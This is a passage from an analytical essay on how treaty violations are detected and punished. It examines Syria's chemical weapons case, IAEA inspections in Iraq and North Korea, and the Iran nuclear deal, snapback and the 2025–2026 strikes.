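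Syria's declaration was incomplete. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 problems that OPCW experts have raised since 2014, of which they had resolved only 7 by May 2026. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW suspects that more than 100 others were involved in the programme.

Assad's forces also kept using chemical weapons. The Security Council had promised in 2013 to act if Syria broke the agreement, but it needed a new vote to do so. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. A year later Syrian forces dropped chlorine on Douma, and the United States, Britain and France bombed sites linked to the chemical programme.

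Russia also used its veto to end a joint UN–OPCW investigation into who was responsible for the attacks. OPCW members then voted in 2018 to let the organisation's own investigators name the perpetrators. Their first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days in July 2020 to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, disclose everything it still had and correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of this.

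In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against (including Russia, China and Iran) and 34 abstentions. The OPCW had never before imposed this penalty on a member, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syria kept its membership and all its obligations. Losing its vote in The Hague was a small penalty for a government fighting a civil war, and the suspension brought no new disclosures.

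Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in from March 2025. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The next month Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions that Assad's government had hidden, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August the authorities destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

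The work is far from finished. The OPCW's director-general told members in a speech that inspectors had found what they believe to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons in early November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Evidence can disappear even when the government cooperates. The army has been investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders went missing from a site near Aleppo.

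The OPCW restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 problems remained open. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete all the measures first, but in November 2025 the members allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights on the basis of progress. Abdulghany stresses that this exception applies only to Syria. The exception seems sensible, since the new government was helping to expose its predecessor's weapons, but a future violator may conclude that the members will relax their conditions.

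### Do violators need help or punishment?

Scholars disagree about whether violators mainly need help or punishment. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally mean to keep their treaties, a position that became known as the management school. They attributed most violations to ambiguous text, a government's lack of money or skill, or changes that take longer than the negotiators expected. Because sanctions are costly and hard to organise and do little about these causes, Chayes and Chayes preferred openness, help in settling disputes, technical assistance and steady pressure on governments to explain themselves.

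George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied for the enforcement school in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They suspected that compliance is high because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it requires a large change from what states would do without it. Each party to a deeper treaty usually has more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so the treaty needs a heavier punishment.

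The formula from the earlier section shows why good compliance may not mean that enforcement is strong. Suppose a violator has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and punished, and the punishment is a loss of 30. Complying is then at least as good as cheating only if the gain from cheating is 7.5 or less. Governments that understand this will sign a treaty under which cheating would gain them 5 and refuse one under which it would gain them 30. Every treaty in force will have perfect compliance, but the same enforcement would fail under the treaty they refused, which would need a punishment of 120.

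The missed American and Russian deadlines fit the management school well. Money and technical help brought the Russian destruction programme closer to completion, and sanctions would probably have delayed it. But the treaty required less change than the figure of 72,304 tonnes suggests. Before the convention existed, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in the 1980s, and the two countries had agreed to deep cuts in 1990. Destroying the old weapons was expensive but did little to reduce either country's military strength.

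Syria's record until 2024 supports the enforcement school. The threat of air strikes achieved in weeks what diplomacy had not, and then years of technical meetings failed to get a complete declaration from a government that did not want to give one. Since Assad's fall, the obstacles have been much closer to those Chayes and Chayes described. They include landmines, damaged sites and missing records, and the OPCW estimates that it needs about 12.3 million euros in extra funds for 2027. Because the government's aims have changed, resolving the remaining problems now requires help rather than pressure.

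The Soviet biological programme was also a deliberate violation, so assistance would not have stopped it. Greater openness might have helped a little, since Alibek and some of his colleagues believed they were keeping up with a secret American programme. But Soviet leaders had little punishment to fear. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's model, the other parties punish a violator by suspending their own compliance for a while, much as the United States and the Soviet Union could match each other's missiles. The United States did not want its germ weapons back, so it could not credibly threaten to match the Soviet programme.

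Punishing a major power in other ways has proved difficult too. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Novichok attack and the death of the opposition activist Alexei Navalny, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reported. The sanctions came eight years after the attack and are unlikely to harm the Russian state much.

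## Iraq and North Korea: nuclear inspection and what followed a finding

IAEA inspectors have confronted governments over secret sites, which chemical weapons inspectors have never had the chance to do. In the early 1990s they uncovered hidden work in Iraq and North Korea, both of which had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Iraq lost its programme, but North Korea kept its own and now has several dozen warheads by most estimates.

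### What the treaty asks and what inspectors measure

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to pass the weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party renounces nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material, and in return keeps the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Most governments think that right includes enrichment, so a party can come close to making bomb material without breaking the treaty.

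The model for safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Its stated aim is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". The main method is bookkeeping. Each plant keeps records, and inspectors take their own measurements to check them. For each part of a plant they calculate

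material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is rarely zero, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to the inside of pipes. This hardly matters at a small reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel rods. But in a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as a significant quantity, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, so enough plutonium for ten bombs could go missing within the margin of error. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, which record movements between visits, and seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container.

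How often IAEA inspectors check nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could use it in a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that detection time should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into bomb components, assuming the state has everything else ready. The usual goals are one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These goals leave other governments very little time to respond. A state with plutonium metal might need only a week or two to shape it, so even a monthly check done on schedule could come too late.

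Inspectors report non-compliance to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to a Board of 35 governments. If the Board agrees, the IAEA's statute requires it to inform the Security Council. The Board may report a state without proof of a bomb if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) explains that the negotiators wanted a realistic standard of proof because inspectors were unlikely ever to find a weapon. He thinks the evidence should still make diversion more likely than not. By 2022 the Board had reported six states (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), and Carlson was surprised that governments had still not agreed on a definition of non-compliance. The Board reported Iran again in September 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

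### A quarter of Tuwaitha

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and declared its nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Twice a year inspectors visited two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), and the inspectors did not look at the rest.

The IAEA's inspectors had to check that declared material was where the records put it, and in Iraq it was. The agency could demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so over suspected undeclared material. It also had no satellites or spies to help it decide where to look. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium at other sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Its main plant, at Al Tarmiya, separated the isotopes with large electromagnets, a wasteful method from the Manhattan Project that few outsiders expected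 anyone to revive.

Iraq also planned to misuse the declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and build one bomb within months. Inspectors visited only twice a year, so Iraq might have removed the fuel just after one visit and finished much of the work before the next. The Gulf War stopped the plan in January 1991, and the IAEA did not learn of it until 1995.

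### Inspectors with an embargo behind them

In April 1991 the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its long-range missiles, and let inspectors supervise their removal. Until it did so, other countries could not buy its oil. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

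Much of Iraq's nuclear programme was still undiscovered after the bombing. The American target list contained two nuclear sites when the air war began, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

Iraq's declaration of 27 April listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium ore plant but left out the enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya and the weapons laboratory at Al Atheer, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In June, acting on American intelligence, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the enrichment magnets out of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. On 7 July, when new air strikes were a real possibility, Iraq admitted that it had enriched uranium by electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical methods. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's investigation of the 2003 war, reproduces the admission. In September inspectors found bomb-design papers in Baghdad,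 and Iraqi troops held the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the documents.

British intelligence concluded that, without the war, Iraq could have made its first weapon by 1993, two years earlier than previously thought. According to the Iraq Inquiry, inspectors had supervised the destruction of most of the large installations by the end of 1992. But Iraq was still hiding things. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq confirmed the IAEA's long-held suspicion that the centrifuge work had taken place in Rashdiya, a suburb of Baghdad, and not at Tuwaitha.

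Inspection succeeded in Iraq under conditions that ordinary safeguards lacked. Inspectors could go almost anywhere, governments gave them intelligence, and Iraq lost oil income for as long as it resisted. Few states would accept such terms unless they had just lost a war.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA tried to make some of these powers available in peacetime. In May 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. The IAEA later explained that Iraq and North Korea had shown that inspectors also needed to look for undeclared material. A state that accepts the protocol reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a declared nuclear site, usually at a day's notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also take swabs to test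 for uranium particles.

The IAEA has argued that inspectors with these powers in 1991 would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. That seems right for Tuwaitha, but Al Tarmiya was not a declared site, so inspectors would have needed a tip before they could ask to see it.

The protocol is also voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline to sign it. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states with both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol. For 31 states without the protocol, it could conclude this only about declared material.

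### A clean finding that did not prevent a war

By December 1998 the IAEA had no important questions left about nuclear disarmament in Iraq, according to a report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. That month the inspectors left ahead of American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. The embargo continued. Roberts notes that American leaders had hinted they would not lift it while Saddam Hussein remained in power, even if the inspectors cleared Iraq. Those hints gave Saddam less reason to cooperate.

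Many governments still believed that Iraq was hiding weapons, partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed some in 1991 and kept poor records. A tally published by the Parliament of Australia, for example, lists 50 missile warheads that UNSCOM could not account for. The inspectors could not tell whether Iraq had hidden or destroyed them.

The discoveries of 1991 had also embarrassed the intelligence agencies. The Iraq Inquiry found that British analysts afterwards tended to assume the worst about Iraq. Because of Iraq's past concealment, even a failure to find weapons looked suspicious. A Washington Institute account of UNSCOM's work treats three hidden Iraqi nuclear devices as real, though none was ever found, and explains that inspectors might no longer be able to find them because Iraq kept changing how it hid them.

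South Africa shows how much cooperation helps. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, describes in *Verifying Disarmament* (2023) how the country revealed in 1993 that it had built seven nuclear devices and secretly dismantled them. Inspectors had not seen the dismantling, but South Africa had volunteered the information and opened its sites and records, and other governments accepted the result.

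Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under threat of invasion. American officials said that Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that the tubes were suitable for ordinary rockets and would not work in centrifuges without modification. On 7 March 2003 he told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme after three months of inspections. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later.

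The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than 1,000 people, then searched the country with no Iraqi government to obstruct it. Its 2004 report concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam had hoped to rebuild once sanctions ended, and had let Iran think he might still be armed. The earlier inspectors had missed a few things, including centrifuge parts and drawings that an Iraqi scientist buried in his garden in 1991 and handed over after the invasion. These would have helped Iraq restart its nuclear programme, but they were not a working programme.

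The inspectors' judgement on Iraq in 2003 was much better than that of the governments that overruled them. The war also weakened deterrence, as a false alarm does, by punishing a state that had already disarmed.

### Dating North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors checked this declaration by taking swabs and waste samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre.

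Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

2^(t/14.3) − 1,

or about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. A single operation should give a single date. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea's plutonium also failed to match the waste that should have come from making it, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

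The inspectors knew that the declaration was false, but they could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Sampling more waste might have shown which. According to a United Nations document, the United States gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two undeclared structures, of a type used to store nuclear waste, that North Korea had tried to disguise by planting trees. Late in 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked to take samples there. A North Korean minister replied that this would not be "normal" on such a visit.

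In February 1993 Blix formally demanded a special inspection. A special inspection resembles a challenge inspection, except that the agency requests it, not a rival government. North Korea refused, saying the buildings were military. The Board endorsed the demand on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear group, it suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

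The Board reported the case to the Security Council in April, but the Council only called on North Korea to comply. North Korea then claimed a "unique" status under the treaty. Its letter to the United Nations (1994) shows that it would let inspectors check that it had diverted nothing since February 1993, but not investigate what it had done before then.

### The freeze and its collapse

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors select any for testing, which destroyed much of the evidence of the reactor's history. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. The Clinton administration sought sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties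 in its first 90 days.

Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, an international consortium would build it two power reactors less suited to bomb-making, and the United States would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The inspection that had started the dispute would wait until the first new reactor was well advanced. Roberts writes that many saw the deal as the only alternative to a war that neither China nor Russia would support. The American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, believed sanctions had been instrumental in getting North Korea to agree.

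The freeze lasted eight years, and inspectors at Yongbyon confirmed that North Korea separated no plutonium there. North Korea also stopped work on two larger reactors that could have produced enough for about thirty bombs a year. But it secretly acquired centrifuge technology, and in October 2002 American officials confronted it about this. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that the withdrawal notice it had suspended in 1993 had only one day left to run.

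Critics of the American decision point out that the centrifuges were probably years from producing enough uranium for a bomb, while the fuel rods could yield plutonium within months once the inspectors left. Defenders reply that continuing the oil deliveries would have rewarded a second violation. The critics seem to have the better argument on timing, since North Korea did use the rods, and the Security Council took no action when the IAEA Board reported the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, more than thirteen years after the Board backed Blix's demand.

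### What sanctions did

The Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions five days after the test. North Korea tested five more devices by September 2017, and the Council gradually tightened the sanctions. By the end of that year it had banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea's recorded exports fell by roughly nine-tenths between 2016 and 2018.

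These losses clearly mattered to North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, he offered to close facilities at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the main sanctions of 2016 and 2017, but he did not offer to give up his weapons. By then North Korea had a tested arsenal. For sanctions to work, it had to give up weapons it already had, and getting a state to do that is usually harder than deterring it from building them. The IAEA was monitoring events mainly through satellite images and was ready to return if governments reached a deal, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

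From 2009 a UN panel of eight experts tracked how North Korea evaded the sanctions, for example by transferring oil between ships at sea. In its last years the panel was investigating the theft of about $3 billion in 58 suspected cyberattacks. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. China abstained, and the other thirteen Security Council members voted in favour. By then Russia was using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, and acquiring them broke sanctions Russia had voted for.

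The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force because lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. Eleven governments later set up their own monitoring team without the UN's authority. Russia's veto protected the violator by ending the panel's collection of evidence, though it could not remove the sanctions. Under the snapback provision in the Iran agreement, a veto could bring sanctions back, but the provision gave no one a way to make Russia enforce them.

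### Iklé's argument and the two cases

Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in 1961, when diplomats were discussing a nuclear test ban and the debate was mostly about how to detect a hidden explosion. He thought a violator fears the response rather than the discovery, so he wanted planners to study what an opponent "may do to escape the penalty of being detected" (quoted in Roberts). He doubted that economic sanctions would hold without military measures behind them, and he expected violators to exploit the weaknesses of international organisations.

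North Korea used all three means of escape that Iklé had named. It discouraged a military response with artillery that could hit Seoul. It circumvented its obligations by half-completing a withdrawal, and later sanctions by smuggling. It also absorbed hardship, including a 1990s famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people without loosening the government's hold on power.

Governments may be even more reluctant to respond to a violation than Iklé thought, since he assumed they would at least want it known. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, which draws on declassified American documents, finds that US leaders deliberately obscured nuclear violations when they believed that a state's progress was irreversible and would encourage others to cheat. They tended to share what they knew when they thought they could still organise a punishment, as they did with the satellite pictures of Yongbyon.

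Iraq faced an embargo and a war because it invaded Kuwait, before anyone knew how far its nuclear work had gone. If Iraq had not invaded and inspectors had somehow found Al Tarmiya, the Security Council might well have responded as weakly as it did to North Korea in 1993.

Inspection was useful in North Korea even though punishment was weak. Inspectors, a fairly neutral source, showed early that the country's declaration was false. Inspection also made the freeze possible, because the United States would hardly have sent oil in return for a promise it could not check. The freeze delayed the arsenal by several years, but inspection could not make any government use that time.

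Punishment without good inspection worked less well in Iraq. After Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment, with a larger staff and budget. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. The 1991 air war missed most of the nuclear sites because the coalition didn't know where they were. In 2003 inspectors in Iraq correctly reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program, but the invasion went ahead. That April, North Korea's government declared that letting inspectors disarm a country invites war rather than preventing it.

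## Iran: inspection combined with automatic sanctions and force

North Korea showed that inspectors achieve little when nobody is willing to act on what they find. In July 2015 Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which was meant to avoid that outcome. Iran accepted unusually close inspection and strict limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, UN sanctions would return, and no friendly government could veto their return. The deal is an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015).

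### A year's warning

Iran agreed to three main limits on enrichment:

- It would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model, the IR-1, for ten years.
- It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years.
- It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas, for 15 years.

Iran would also stop enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it produced little plutonium.

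Before the deal, American officials thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. They wanted to lengthen that to at least a year. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. An IR-1 centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year, so the permitted 5,060 would do about 4,550. Making a bomb's worth of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. The permitted stockpile would have supplied about a quarter of the material with much of the enrichment already done, reducing the total to about 4,400 units. By this rough calculation, the two limits together would have kept Iran just under a year from a bomb's worth of uranium.

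With a little over four times the permitted stockpile, the same centrifuges would have needed only about four months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. So Iran could have shortened the warning time by breaking any one limit, even if it kept to the others. The one-year warning time covered only enrichment, and building a usable weapon would have taken longer.

### From the mine to the centrifuge

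A government that wants to enrich in secret needs uranium and centrifuges that inspectors have not counted. The deal therefore let the IAEA track Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the spinning parts of its centrifuges, the rotor tubes and bellows, for 20 years. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plant at Natanz every day. Instruments there measured the enrichment level continuously, and electronic seals reported whether anyone had opened them.

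For 15 years Iran could enrich uranium only at Natanz, so a centrifuge hall anywhere else would have been a violation, whatever its purpose. The American planners of 1946 had wanted international ownership to provide this advantage, but Iran gave inspectors much of it while keeping its own plants.

The deal also set a timetable for disputes over undeclared sites. The IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the two sides then had 14 days to agree. If they failed, a Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to do it. The commission had eight members (Iran, the six powers and the European Union) and could decide by five votes, so the Americans and Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

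Critics pointed out that 24 days is long enough to empty a building, and the time for clarification added to the delay. But uranium is hard to clean up completely. Inspectors found traces at undeclared Iranian sites many years after the suspected work there. The delay mattered more for work that involves no uranium, such as computer modelling or tests of conventional explosives.

### Sanctions that a veto restores

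Under snapback, a single government could bring back the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2020) divides the procedure into five steps, which take about 65 days if nobody extends them:

1. A government complains to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then have 15 days to consider it. The board's opinion is not binding.
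3. The Joint Commission has five more days to consider that opinion.
4. If the complaining government is still dissatisfied and considers the breach significant, it may notify the Security Council.
5. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If it does not, the sanctions return at midnight on the thirtieth day.

The last step reverses the usual vote. Normally a government that wants sanctions proposes a resolution to impose them, and Russia or China can veto it. Under Resolution 2231, the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, and a veto brought them back. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore them alone, even if the other fourteen members objected. Iran's supporters could not prevent this by refusing to propose a resolution, because the Council's president had to put one to a vote if nobody else did.

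This solved Baruch's problem with the veto, but it let the accusing government judge whether Iran had broken the deal. The penalty was also all or nothing. Iran had stated in advance that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so a government that used snapback over a small breach risked losing the limits and the extra inspections. The provision would also expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal came into effect.

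### The reward disappears

Sanctions relief began in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had dismantled equipment as required. For the next two years the agency's reports showed Iran keeping to the main limits. Its stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, slightly exceeded the agreed 130 tonnes twice in 2016, and Iran shipped the excess abroad.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. He objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so European firms left even though their governments stayed in the deal. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under 1 million by mid-2019.

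Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits in steps it announced in advance. In July 2019 it passed the 300-kilogram and 3.67 per cent limits, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent in April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020. Within three weeks they had extended the talks indefinitely, according to a chart by Iran Watch. In August the United States tried to use snapback, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the attempt, most of them because the United States had left the deal. The UN sanctions did not return until September 2025, more than six years after Iran's first breach. Snapback was automatic only after a government chose to use it, and the Europeans hesitated because they wanted to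 save what was left of the deal.

Meanwhile the inspectors were losing access. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and allowing most of the deal's extra monitoring, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's cameras and other equipment. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges, rotors and ore concentrate, and they will not be able to reconstruct the record. They still visited the declared enrichment plants, so they knew how much uranium Iran was enriching there, but they could no longer say how many centrifuges it might have elsewhere.

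### The finding, the strikes and the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and sites. Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 per cent broke the 2015 deal but was not part of this finding. Before the war the agency had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

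That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

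The European governments then had to use snapback before it expired. They offered to delay it if Iran returned to talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. When that failed, they notified the Security Council on 28 August. On 19 September, four members voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution needed nine votes to pass, so no veto was necessary. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same count. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September, 30 days after the notification.

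Iran, Russia and China called the move void. They argued that the Europeans had not completed the dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves by failing to deliver trade and by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in 2023. The Europeans replied that they had opened the procedure in 2020, had never left the deal and were responding to serious breaches. The Europeans seem to have the better case on the text, because Resolution 2231 requires only that a participating state notify the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance. The argument that a party should not punish a breach after failing to keep its own side is stronger on grounds of fairness than on the text. The IAEA now reports on Iran under the restored resolutions, but Russia and China do not accept that the resolutions bind them.

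Snapback could also add little economic pressure, because the American sanctions of 2018 had already done most of the damage and the UN measures contained no general ban on buying Iranian oil. The return of the UN sanctions also set back inspections. Iran had agreed in Cairo on 9 September to procedures for new inspections, but it declared the agreement void after the sanctions returned and formally ended it on 20 November, when the IAEA's Board demanded an account of its uranium.

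### What inspectors can see in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended American–Iranian talks in Geneva. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. The agency again stopped its inspections.

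The fighting died down in April, and in June the two governments signed a preliminary deal to end the war. Grossi said that Iran's promise not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). Later that month, Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. They did not resume at the bombed sites, and by November the talks had stalled.

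On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Board had put off this step three times since finding Iran in non-compliance, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the vote "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can veto new measures.

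Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, but in the third quarter of 2026 inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, which neither bombing campaign had disabled. The table compares what inspectors knew just before the first strikes with what they knew in November 2026.

| | 12 June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Near-daily inspections | Bushehr only |
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unverified |
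| Less enriched uranium hexafluoride | About 8,600 kg | Amount and location unverified |
| New plant at Isfahan | Declared, with a visit due the next day | Precise location and condition unknown |
| Stock of centrifuges | Unknown since 2021 | Unknown |

The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a first bomb. Iran's missing uranium, enriched to 60 per cent, contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten. It probably survived the June 2025 strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and Reuters reported in The Straits Times that the IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. Satellite pictures have shown vehicles at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of the uranium, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

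### What force gained and what it cost

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants. Grossi said in late 2025 that it had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to build a bomb, though a country with the knowledge can rebuild. But the other governments lost most of their ability to detect a breakout.

The loss is serious because uranium at 60 per cent needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Enriching enough of it for one bomb takes about 60 separative work units, roughly 1 per cent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. A hidden hall with 170 of Iran's newer IR-6 centrifuges, each doing perhaps five units a year, could finish in under a month. Nobody outside Iran knows whether it has such a hall. Before the strikes, Iran could have moved faster at its declared plants, but inspectors would probably have noticed within days that the uranium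 was gone. Now a breakout might take longer to prepare, but the first visible sign of it could be a nuclear test.

Force also made inspection more dangerous for Iran. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state refuses inspection that would show its rival where to attack. Iran made a version of this argument in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), saying it had no "solid guarantee" that inspection data would not guide further attacks. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. An accurate report on where the remaining uranium is would be very useful to the United States and Israel, though they hardly needed inspectors to find Natanz or Fordow.

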